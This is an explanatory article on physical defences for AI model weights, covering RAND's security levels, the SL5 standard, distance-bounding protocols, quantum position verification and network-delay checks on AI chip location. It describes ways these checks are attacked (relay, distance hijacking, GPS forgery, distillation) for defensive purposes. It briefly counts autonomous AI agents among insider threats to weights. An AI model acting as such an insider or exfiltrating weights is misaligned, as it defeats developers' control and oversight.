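# Physical presence and distance as controls on access to AI model weights

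## Why physical limits matter for protecting model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, these numbers are stored in very large tables. Running the model mostly means converting a user's text into numbers and passing them through those tables. Companies that keep their weights private sell access to the model's answers. A customer sends a question to the company's servers and gets a reply, but the file of weights stays on the servers. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the company.

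Physical controls on model weights are defences that depend on where something is, such as a person in a guarded room, a chip in a known building, or a cable that ends at a wall. They work alongside ordinary security tools, such as passwords and encryption, and matter most against attackers who can get past those tools.

### What a thief gains, and where the copies are

A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, a US policy research organisation, supplied much of the field's vocabulary. It focused on weights because so much expense ends up in one file, citing training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of this, and RAND listed only two other things the thief would need. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024. The other is the model's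 architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, which a thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

Copies of the weights also exist in many places. During training, the weights sit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report that hardware in these dense clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly. Training jobs therefore save frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which work can resume, to the data centre's storage systems. Serving customers requires more copies, because each group of chips that answers questions needs the weights close by. Researchers also use the weights, for instance to train a finished model further on a narrower task. RAND counted five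 environments: training, research, the developer's internal use, public service over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, added researchers' own laptops, though she expected keeping weights there to become less common.

A physical defence protects only the copies of the weights inside it. RAND therefore treated gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections.

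Theft of weights is also permanent. A company can replace leaked passwords, but it cannot recall a copied model, which will keep working on the thief's hardware. Because the original stays in place, the owner may not notice the theft. Thiergart pointed out that a thief can remove the developer's pre-release safety training, and that the developer loses all say over who uses the model and for what. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers also lose control when they choose to publish weights. RAND counted one definite leak of weights and one debatable one, each involving a model near the frontier at the time, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Newer models eventually overtake a stolen one, which limits how long the loss matters commercially but does not reduce the harm the stolen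 model can already do.

### How weights get out

RAND sorted 38 attack methods into nine categories. Five broader categories are enough for judging physical defences: remote intrusion, insiders, physical theft, the supply chain and imitation.

In a remote intrusion, the attacker gets in over a network, through a software flaw or a stolen login. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from a competitor's AI. Remote attacks need a network connection, so the most direct physical defense is to cut connections.

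Insiders already have access. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. RAND's experts disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and Guo and Tomlinson now count autonomous AI agents as insiders. Cutting a cable does little to stop someone who works on the protected side of it. Rules about who may be in the room, and with whom, are more relevant to this risk.

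Physical theft means taking or tampering with the machines or disks. RAND's list of physical attacks includes planting a portable device, an armed break-in and, at the extreme, a military takeover. The defences are guards, locks and tamper-resistant hardware.

A supply-chain attack arrives inside something the developer bought or downloaded. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, which attackers targeted in December 2022 through a malicious add-on package. Isolation helps only partly, because the developer's own staff may carry the compromised component into the isolated system. But isolation can still make it harder for that component to send anything back to the attackers.

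An attacker can imitate a model without copying its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of extraction attempts against its Claude models, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (2026). Walls around a data centre do almost nothing to prevent this, because the model is meant to send answers to users outside. Developers have to rely on other measures, such as watching for suspicious patterns of queries, or not release the model to the public.

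### Four physical primitives

A security primitive is a basic guarantee that designers use to build larger protections. For example, encryption guarantees that someone without the key cannot read a message, and many systems, including online banking, rely on that guarantee. Four primitives concern place (nearness, isolation, a person's physical presence and jurisdiction), and each establishes less than it may first appear to.

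A device can show that it is within a certain distance of another by replying quickly enough. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives one microsecond after the question was sent must come from a device within about 150 metres. This check does not show who controls the device or what software it runs, so a chip controlled by an attacker would pass if it were in the right building.

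Calling a system isolated means claiming that it has no data connections to the outside, except any that its builders chose. The claim covers cables and radio links but not people, who can carry a disk out the door. Data can also leave a system that has no outside cable. RAND's catalogue includes digital access to networks without outside connections, and leaks through the faint emissions from electronic equipment.

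Bodily presence means that a particular person, or pair of people, was in the room when something happened. Requiring it forces an attacker to send or recruit someone whom guards can see and police can arrest. But it does not prove that person's intentions. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and placing an agent as a job candidate, each of which would give the attacker someone with a valid badge.

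Jurisdiction is the claim that weights or chips are on territory where a given law applies, so that a regulator can demand an inspection or a court can punish a breach. It is the weakest of the four barriers, since a law does not physically prevent copying and may not reach a thief abroad. It also requires someone to check where the hardware really is. The local state may itself be the attacker, and RAND warned that developers would have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil.

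Designers combine basic controls because each leaves different gaps. A room with no outside connection still needs a rule about who may enter, and enforcing a law on where chips may be kept requires some way of locating them.

### Why size helps with weights and not with keys

Weights have one property that makes physical limits unusually attractive: they are big. RAND put the weights of leading models in 2024 at terabytes, expected them to grow, and noted that this bulk makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. The time needed to move a file is

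T = S / R

where S is its size in bits and R is the rate of the connection in bits per second. Take 1 terabyte of weights as an illustration, which is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, and an intruder could finish it overnight. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, about 93 days, and the defenders have three months in which to notice. Hardware limits on outbound data rest on this arithmetic.

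The formula is only as accurate as the value of R, which has to include every route out of the building, known and unknown. Someone can carry out a terabyte on a disk in their pocket in the time it takes to walk to the car park, so a slow network connection gives little protection without a guarded door.

A typical cryptographic key, the secret number that unlocks encrypted data, has only 256 bits and crosses the slower of the two connections in 0.256 milliseconds. Slowing the connection to one bit per second would not protect the key, which would still cross in under five minutes, whereas the terabyte of weights would take some 250,000 years. A slow leak, such as a faint signal that escapes from a chip's power supply, is therefore close to harmless for weights but could expose an entire key.

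The two problems are connected, because developers encrypt stored weights. An attacker who has obtained an encrypted copy, perhaps from a poorly guarded backup, needs only the key to decrypt it, so the relevant S is 256 bits. Limits on volume cannot protect a secret that small. The key needs hardware that never releases it and strict rules on who may use it. RAND's benchmark for the highest level of security rules out any backup means of recovering keys.

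Some secrets other than keys are also small. Thiergart observed that an algorithmic insight worth stealing may be only a couple of lines of code, which makes it harder to secure than the weights. RAND noted that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out in their head.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND defined five classes of attacking operation by resources and skill, called OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

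| Level | Operations it should stop | Some of the physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Use of cloud providers' data centres |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards, authorised entry, logs of visitors |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for unauthorised devices |
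| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, most communication disabled in hardware |

The higher security levels in the table depend more on physical location. RAND held that at SL4 and above, developers should no longer trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND said that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to stop most of that class's operations. It judged SL5 unachievable in 2024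 and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

These levels summarise expert opinion, and the experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nobody has tested these benchmarks against the attackers they describe, so a level is best read as a rough estimate of the effort needed to counter a given threat.

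The leading developers appear to be well short of the highest security level. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection has some merit, but the company had already stated in its own August 2026 risk report that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown software flaws.

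### The SL5 Standard and its attacker

RAND's benchmark for SL5 included measures that still needed development. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, set out to turn the benchmark into something companies could build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports over 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. By March 2026, the technical side alone had about 100 participants.

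That month the group issued *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft labelled version 0.1. A web edition, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was updated on June 4, 2026 and has the same version number. The draft is written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and it covers only what companies must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip designs. Its central design is a network cut off from the outside world, with a more restricted zone inside it for the weights. The aim is to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgments list senior security staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. The team has since begun building mock SL5 data centres in coordination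 with AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme.

The draft's threat model describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They spend years on the operation, have a budget of up to $1 billion, and can draw on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND observed that states reuse their tools, so one more operation costs them far less than the tools cost to develop. A billion dollars therefore buys more for such a state than it would for an attacker without those resources.

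It is also about five times the training cost that RAND cited for Gemini Ultra. Spending that much makes sense if the stolen model is worth far more to the thief than models once cost to train. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider such a case, a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models are valuable more for speeding up further discoveries than for serving customers. For the same reason, their scope is wider than RAND's. They want to protect research software and the models' inputs and outputs as well as the weights, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft. They leave open whether a private company, without the government's powers to investigate its staff, can vet people well enough to withstand this kind of attacker.

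## Distance-bounding protocols that prove a device is nearby

Many doors and computers check an electronic badge by challenge and response. The reader, called the verifier, sends a random number. The badge, called the prover, combines the number with a secret key and returns the result. A correct result shows that the key was used but not where, because the result is the same no matter how far it travels.

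### The relay problem

Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, described how attackers exploit this gap with a relay attack, which uses two radios. One radio sits near the reader and imitates a badge. The other sits near a real badge, possibly without its owner's knowledge, and imitates a reader. The radios pass every message between the two, so the reader accepts a badge that is far away. Longer keys and better ciphers don't prevent this, because the attacker never has to break the encryption.

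The idea of a relay attack predates contactless cards. *Security of Distance-Bounding* (2017), a survey, traces it to a puzzle that Conway posed in 1976. A player challenges two chess grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other. The grandmasters are therefore playing each other, and the player in the middle wins one game or draws both without knowing how to play.

In 1987 Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio applied the relay trick to computer security. Adi Shamir had said that an identification protocol he had co-designed would stay secure after a million uses in a shop owned by the Mafia. The three replied that the shop could relay the customer's answers somewhere else, and they named the attack mafia fraud (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015, *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols*). Practical attacks on contactless cards, phones and keyless cars came much later. By 2015 people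 could buy equipment online for relaying car key signals.

### Timing single bits

A relayed message travels further, so the answer arrives later, and a verifier with a precise enough clock can detect the delay. But the delay is tiny compared with the rest of the exchange. A simple badge may need several milliseconds for its cryptographic calculation, and light travels 300 kilometres in one millisecond, so a small variation in computing time would hide a relay across a city.

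In *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, first presented at a 1993 conference, Brands and Chaum (1994) dealt with this by moving all the slow cryptography out of the timed part. Their protocol, designed with cash machines in mind, has three phases.

1. Setup. The prover picks n random bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the verifier cannot read the bits yet, and the prover can no longer change them.
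2. Rapid bit exchange. The verifier sends one random challenge bit, αᵢ, and starts a clock. The prover immediately returns βᵢ = αᵢ ⊕ mᵢ, where the symbol ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The verifier stops the clock when the reply arrives. They do this n times.
3. Verification. The prover opens the commitment and signs the full list of challenges and replies. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the replies fit the committed bits, and checks the times.

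Each part of the protocol blocks a way of cheating. The reply depends on the challenge, so a prover that answers before the challenge arrives has to guess. Without the commitment, it could send any bit early and choose mᵢ afterwards to fit. The signature guards against an attacker near the verifier who tries to collect the distant prover's replies in advance. To get those replies, the attacker must send the prover made-up challenges, and the prover then signs the made-up list. That list matches the real one with a probability of only (1/2)ⁿ.

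### From nanoseconds to metres

The clock reading gives an upper limit on the distance d:

d ≤ c(t − p)/2

Here t is the round-trip time, p is the time the prover needs to process the challenge, and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. We divide by two because the signal travels out and back. Suppose a reply arrives after 100 nanoseconds and the prover needs 80 nanoseconds for processing. That leaves 20 nanoseconds of travel, in which light covers 6 metres, so the prover is at most 3 metres away. A timing error of one microsecond would add 150 metres to that figure.

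A door reader has to decide whether a device is close enough, so *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (Jangid, Engelmann and Lin, 2026) expresses the relation between distance and reply time as a deadline. The reply must arrive within 2d/c + p, where d is the greatest distance the system allows, c is the speed of light and p is the processing time. With a limit of 3 metres and 80 nanoseconds of processing, the deadline is 100 nanoseconds.

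The verifier cannot measure how long the prover spends on processing, so it subtracts an assumed value. A dishonest prover with faster hardware can therefore appear closer than it is. If the verifier allows 80 nanoseconds and the prover's device answers instantly, the device can be 15 metres away and still pass a 3-metre check. Engineers work hard to shorten the processing time for this reason. With an allowance of one nanosecond, a faster device can gain at most 15 centimetres.

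The precision of the distance measurement is also limited by the radio signal's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it occupies. The resolution is roughly c/B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. Hancke and Kuhn calculated that a common type of contactless card, with about 300 kilohertz of data bandwidth, could resolve distance only to about a kilometre. They proposed ultra-wideband radio instead, which sends very short pulses and can resolve 30 centimetres or less.

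### A cheaper protocol, and what it gives up

Signatures and commitments take a lot of computation for a badge with no battery, so Hancke and Kuhn removed both. In their protocol, the prover and verifier share a secret key. During setup, the verifier sends a nonce, a number it will never reuse for this purpose, and both devices feed the nonce and the key into the same function. The output is 2n random-looking bits, which they split into two rows of n.

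In the rapid exchange, the prover returns the next bit of the first row if the challenge bit is 0, or of the second row if it is 1, and erases the bit it did not use. Looking up one of two stored bits takes almost no time and very little circuitry. The verifier has worked out both rows itself, so it needs no further message and only has to compare the replies and check the times.

The lack of a final signature helps an attacker who queries the real badge early with guessed challenges. Half of the guesses are right and give the attacker the correct reply. When a guess is wrong, the badge has erased the bit that the attacker needed, so the attacker has to guess the reply and is right half of the time. The chance of surviving one round is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the chance of surviving all n rounds is (3/4)ⁿ, compared with (1/2)ⁿ against Brands and Chaum's protocol.

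With n = 32, an attacker's chance of success is (1/2)³², or about one in 4.3 billion, against Brands and Chaum's protocol and (3/4)³², or about one in 10,000, against Hancke and Kuhn's. If a reader accepted one attempt every ten seconds and never locked, an attacker could expect to get through Hancke and Kuhn's protocol in a little over a day, compared with more than 1,300 years for Brands and Chaum's. But extra rounds are easy to add, and 78 rounds of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol give slightly better protection than 32 of Brands and Chaum's. Hancke and Kuhn suggested using 80 to 256 rounds.

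An attacker who could run the badge twice on the same nonce, with opposite challenges, would collect both rows. One remedy is for the badge to add its own nonce, so that no two runs produce the same rows.

### Four kinds of fraud

The probabilities above apply when an outsider attacks a badge that follows the rules. The badge's holder may also cheat, and researchers now distinguish four attacks by who lies and who helps.

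| Attack | What happens | What a protocol needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia fraud | An outsider relays between the verifier and a distant, honest prover | Fast replies that depend on a fresh challenge and on a secret of the prover |
| Distance fraud | A dishonest prover, acting alone, pretends to be closer than it is | Replies that the prover cannot work out before the challenge arrives |
| Terrorist fraud | A distant, dishonest prover helps an accomplice near the verifier, but keeps its long-term key to itself | Replies that an accomplice cannot give without learning the long-term key |
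| Distance hijacking | A dishonest prover passes off an honest device's timed exchange as its own | A cryptographic link between the timed replies and the identity of the device that sent them |

Brands and Chaum's protocol limits the chance of successful distance fraud to (1/2)ⁿ, compared with (3/4)ⁿ for Hancke and Kuhn's. The second limit is higher because a dishonest prover knows both rows in advance and can answer early without risk wherever they contain the same bit, which is about half the time. Neither protocol was designed to resist terrorist fraud, but Avoine and colleagues list later designs that resist it, some with security proofs.

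Protection against terrorist fraud assumes that the cheat would rather fail than hand over the key. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service might hand it over willingly. If the key is sealed in a badge that never reveals it, even to its holder, the employee cannot hand it over, and the accomplice can only relay the badge's messages, which is ordinary mafia fraud.

*Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example similar to an AI company's situation. Staff in a secure facility log in wirelessly to a computer that holds sensitive information, and a distance check is meant to ensure that they are inside the building. An attacker with a stolen smartcard sits in a van in the car park. When an employee indoors logs in, the attacker lets the employee's device complete the timed exchange, then substitutes a signature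 from the stolen card at the end, so the computer registers the stolen card as inside the building.

Cremers and colleagues found that every proposed protocol with Brands and Chaum's structure was open to hijacking, and that those modelled on Hancke and Kuhn's were less vulnerable. The key-revealing defence against terrorist fraud does not help here, since a thief has no reason to protect a stolen key. Cremers and colleagues proposed repairs that required no extra messages or cryptographic operations. They also warned that any distance-bounding protocol may become vulnerable if a different one runs in the same place, so a facility has reason to use one protocol throughout.

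### Measured performance

For years, radio hardware was too slow for distance-bounding protocols. A normal radio has to convert an incoming signal into a bit before it can calculate a reply. In *Realization of RF Distance Bounding* (2010), Rasmussen and Čapkun put this delay at 50 nanoseconds or more, and cited an estimate of about 170 nanoseconds for the full chain of conversions. If a protocol allows 170 nanoseconds for processing, a cheating device with much faster equipment could appear about 25 metres closer than it is.

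They avoided the conversion by having the prover reflect the challenge without interpreting it during the timed phase. The prover sends the signal back on one of two other frequencies, and the choice of frequency carries its secret bit. The verifier checks afterwards that the reflected signal matches what it sent. Analogue parts handle all the timed processing, which took an average of 0.913 nanoseconds in ten measurements. That delay would let a dishonest prover appear at most about 15 centimetres closer than it is.

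Rasmussen and Čapkun's prototype did not include the switch that selects the frequency, though they argued that it would add very little delay. They showed that a radio can respond fast enough, but they did not measure the accuracy of a working system.

*Secure, Accurate, and Practical Narrow-Band Ranging System* (Abidin, El Soussi and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete prototype, built from commercial Bluetooth chips, that measures distance in two ways. The more accurate method, which is accurate to 30 centimetres, uses phase, the position of a radio wave within its cycle, which shifts as the distance grows. But phase repeats after each full cycle, so an attacker who adds the right delay can make a distant device look close. The prototype therefore also times the signals' flight, which is accurate to about 2 metres, and accepts the phase result only when the timing agrees with it. The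 system is designed to stop relay attacks and does not address cheating by the device being measured.

Standards have since brought ranging to consumer equipment. According to *Channel Modeling for Phase-Based Ranging* (2026), Bluetooth has included a feature for measuring distance to within a metre since version 6.0. That figure describes accuracy between two honest devices, not resistance to interference. For Wi-Fi, a 2023 amendment to the standard added protection to a ranging method that previously had none. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) tested the new mechanisms in simulation and on real hardware, and found that their security depends heavily on how they are configured and that few ordinary devices support them. A company that wanted distance bounding for its doors would have to choose and test the equipment itself.

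### From distance to position

One verifier can establish only that a device is within a sphere. If several verifiers in different places each measure their distance to the device, it must be where their spheres overlap. Four verifiers placed around a region appear able to confirm the device's exact position in three dimensions.

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that checking a device's position by timing its replies to several verifiers fails against provers who work together. In the simplest case, there is a verifier at each end of a line, the claimed position is between them, and one accomplice waits on each side of that position. Each accomplice copies the challenge from the nearer verifier as it passes and forwards it to the other accomplice. Both then have all the challenges in time to compute the answer, and each returns it to the nearer verifier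 exactly when a device at the claimed position would, even though no device is there.

The proof covers every protocol of this kind that uses ordinary (classical) signals, and it holds even if the attackers have limited computing power, so no encryption scheme can make such a protocol secure.

The theorem rules out using position as the only credential. Chandran and colleagues noted that verifiers can avoid this limit by giving provers tamper-proof hardware in advance, containing secrets that nobody can clone. Accomplices without the secret cannot compute the answer, wherever they are. Chandran and colleagues also constructed a protocol that is secure without shared secrets if the verifiers broadcast more random data than the attackers can store. Hardware is the natural choice for a company that issues its own badges, but the guarantee is then only as strong as the badges' resistance to copying.

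### Quantum position verification

The accomplices succeed because they can copy a classical message while letting it pass. Quantum position verification relies on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In a typical protocol, one verifier sends the prover a qubit, for instance a single particle of light whose polarisation encodes one bit. Both verifiers also send ordinary bits, which the prover must combine to find out how to measure the qubit. The prover then measures it and returns the result at once. An accomplice who intercepts the qubit does not yet have the other verifier's bits, so does not know which measurement to make. Nor can the accomplice keep one copy of the qubit while sending another on.

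Two particles can be entangled, meaning that measurements on them give linked results even when they are far apart. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues proved in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that attackers who share enough entanglement can defeat any position-verification protocol, including quantum ones. Quantum protocols therefore assume a limit on how much entanglement the attackers have. Designers try to make the entanglement needed for an attack grow with the number of ordinary bits in each challenge, because ordinary bits are much easier to produce and store than entangled particles.

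Experiments on quantum position verification are recent. *Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025) presented first results towards a demonstration. It also described a practical loophole. Light travels more slowly in optical fibre than through air, so attackers who send signals through air have a time advantage over verifiers who use fibre.

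Two groups reported full demonstrations in 2026. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a NIST building, with verifiers 195 metres apart. The prover passed 326 of 335 runs, each lasting two or four minutes. The threshold for passing was set so that attackers of the assumed kind had at most a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of meeting it. The protocol confined the prover to a region 4.53 times smaller by volume than a classical protocol with the same delays could. The verifiers did not have to trust the quantum equipment, because the statistics of the results would reveal a faulty or rigged device.

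The weak point was the limit on attackers' entanglement. In the stricter of two versions, the analysis assumed that attackers had, on average, no more than 1/250 of the entanglement that the experiment's own light source was designed to produce. Kavuri and colleagues acknowledge that attackers sharing two pairs of particles like those from the source could break the system as built. They proved that longer challenges would fix this. With 999 bits from each verifier, attackers with fewer than eight qubits would need more than 120 quantum operations in each trial. The researchers have not yet run such a version.

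In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026) placed their verifiers 2 kilometres apart and confirmed the prover's position to within 75 metres. They used longer challenges, 40 bits in all, and hollow fibres in which light travels almost as fast as in a vacuum. The biggest source of uncertainty was the prover's memory, which took 117 nanoseconds to look up the right measurement and so accounted for about 35 of the 75 metres.

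Both systems depend on superconducting detectors and specially built links, and neither can yet distinguish one room from another in a large building. Bartusek, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that existing definitions guarantee only that part of a group of attackers that passes the test is at the claimed place. For AI hardware, this means a small device at an approved site could pass while the machines doing the computation were somewhere else. Bartusek and colleagues propose stronger definitions. For a company guarding its own premises, a wall-mounted reader and a well-made badge will be more useful and cost far less. Quantum methods may eventually suit an outside inspector who has no reason to trust the badge.

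### What distance bounding could guard in a weights facility

An administrator's terminal could use distance bounding to unlock only while the administrator's token is within 2 metres, checking again every few seconds. Someone with a stolen password, or with a relay to a token in an employee's pocket at home, would then be unable to unlock it. But an intruder who already controls the terminal through the network could wait until the administrator's token unlocks it.

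Doors are a simpler case, and the closest to existing products. But a distance bound does not show which side of a wall a badge is on. A badge in the corridor may be nearer to the reader than one at the far end of the protected room, and a system accurate to 2 metres cannot reliably distinguish the two sides of a door. Installers would have to place and shield the readers to account for this.

The strongest case for distance bounding is checking the token of someone who holds a decryption key. Keys are small enough to leak in an instant, so it makes sense to add a control at the moment they are used. The hardware that stores the key could decrypt the weights only when the tokens of two authorised people were in the same room. A remote attacker would then need someone on site. The check would not detect one person carrying both tokens.

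The delay for staff should be small. Jangid and colleagues measured 80 to 125 milliseconds for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices to reconnect under a design that includes distance bounding, provided the timed checks run quickly. Suitable hardware is the larger obstacle, for the reasons shown in the Wi-Fi tests.

Searches of published work found no report of an AI developer using distance bounding to protect weights. This is weak evidence about actual practice, since companies have good reason not to disclose their security measures. The closest published proposals concern AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses hardware that would report a chip's location, so that owners could show they had not passed it to a buyer barred by export controls. The verifier may be hundreds of kilometres from the chip and connected to it by an ordinary network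 with delays of milliseconds.

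## Checking the location of AI chips by network delay

To check whether an AI chip is still in Malaysia, a regulator has to send it messages over the internet, from another city or country, and time the replies. Distance bounding works on the same principle, but a door reader is only a few metres from the badge it checks. Delays on the internet run to milliseconds, so this method locates the chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. In much of the world, that is enough to tell one country from another.

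Most published work on checking the location of AI chips is about smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are rough. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports an estimate of 100,000 for 2024 alone, with a possible range from tens of thousands to a million. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the restrictions, cannot reliably tell where a chip goes after its first sale abroad. Location checks could also tell an AI developer whether the hardware running its weights is in the right country.

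### Why satellite positioning is a poor fit

GPS can place a receiver to within about 3 metres under a clear sky, but AI chips sit inside buildings full of metal and electrical interference, where satellite signals often cannot reach. A rooftop antenna would fix the reception, but the chip's owner could still fake the location, which is a worse problem. The receiver calculates and reports its own position, and the owner controls the building, the antenna and its cable. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, so a receiver will accept a good imitation. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a forgery that cost researchers about $200. In another test, researchers steered a yacht off course with forged signals without its instruments registering anything wrong.

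Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast signals that a receiver can authenticate. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using these signals as a supplement for data centres near sensitive borders, though owners would have to install antennas. Internet addresses and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks also give clues to location, but owners can easily disguise them. With a delay check, the verifier measures the delay itself and does not have to trust the position the chip reports.

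### How a delay check works

The servers that time the replies are called landmarks, and the verifier must know exactly where they are. The unsigned outline draws on interviews with seven professors and describes a seven-step process.

1. Landmark placement. An operator rents or installs servers in countries that import many chips, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries. Servers connected directly to local internet providers work best, because private backbone networks can add delay.
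2. Calibration. The landmarks send messages to one another. Since the operator knows the distances between them, the results show how delay relates to distance in each region.
3. Network access. Firewalls in data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside, so the chip's owner has to let the landmarks' messages through.
4. Authentication. The chip proves its identity with a secret key that its maker installed at the factory. Without this step, any computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place.
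5. Timed challenge. Landmarks near the chip's claimed location each time its replies, typically 20 times in a row, and keep the shortest result. Congestion only ever lengthens a reply, so the shortest time is the most informative.
6. Distance estimate. Each landmark converts its shortest time into a maximum distance, which draws a circle on the map. The chip should be where the circles overlap.
7. Repetition. The system repeats the check over hours or days, and flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist.

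Authentication is difficult because most AI chips cannot run the exchange with a landmark themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server does it for them. If that processor could copy the chip's key or use it remotely, it could reply on behalf of a chip in another country. The outline therefore allows the processor only to pass on messages that the AI chip has signed.

The key must also stay inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could extract it. They propose instead recognising each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy.

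The distance calculation is the one a door reader uses, with a different speed. Light in ordinary glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The maximum distance d, in kilometres, is

d = 200 × t / 2

where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. A round trip of 4 milliseconds puts the chip within about 400 kilometres of the landmark.

At this scale the verifier does not need to subtract the chip's processing time. If the chip spends one of the four milliseconds computing its answer, it is within 300 kilometres, so the 400-kilometre limit still holds but is looser than necessary. This closes the loophole that faster hardware creates in short-range systems, but each millisecond of processing adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

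### What a pass and a failure mean

An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by slowing its replies to the landmarks, for example by delaying them or sending them over a longer route. To make the chip look nearer, the replies would have to travel faster than light does in fibre. So if a chip answers a server in Osaka within 4 milliseconds over fibre, and its key is safe, it must be within 400 kilometres of the server.

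A slow reply may mean that the chip is in the wrong country or only that the network is slow. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled about 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500, passing through Stockholm twice. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

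IAPS illustrated the difference with measurements between cities. Suppose a Japanese company registers a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Messages from Tokyo to Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which means the chip could be at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. A circle of that radius around Osaka does not reach China. It touches North Korea, but IAPS thought it extremely unlikely that a chip there could respond so quickly, because the country's network connections are poor.

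Suppose the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds, and the circle's radius grows to 4,848 kilometres, although Shanghai is only about 1,400 kilometres from Osaka. The circle now covers all of Japan and much of China. A chip that really was in Tokyo could produce the same reading on a badly congested line, so the result justifies investigating the company but not accusing it. Regulators therefore have reason to be careful with proposals to make chips slow down or switch off after a failed check. The outline would allow such measures only after thorough testing of the whole system.

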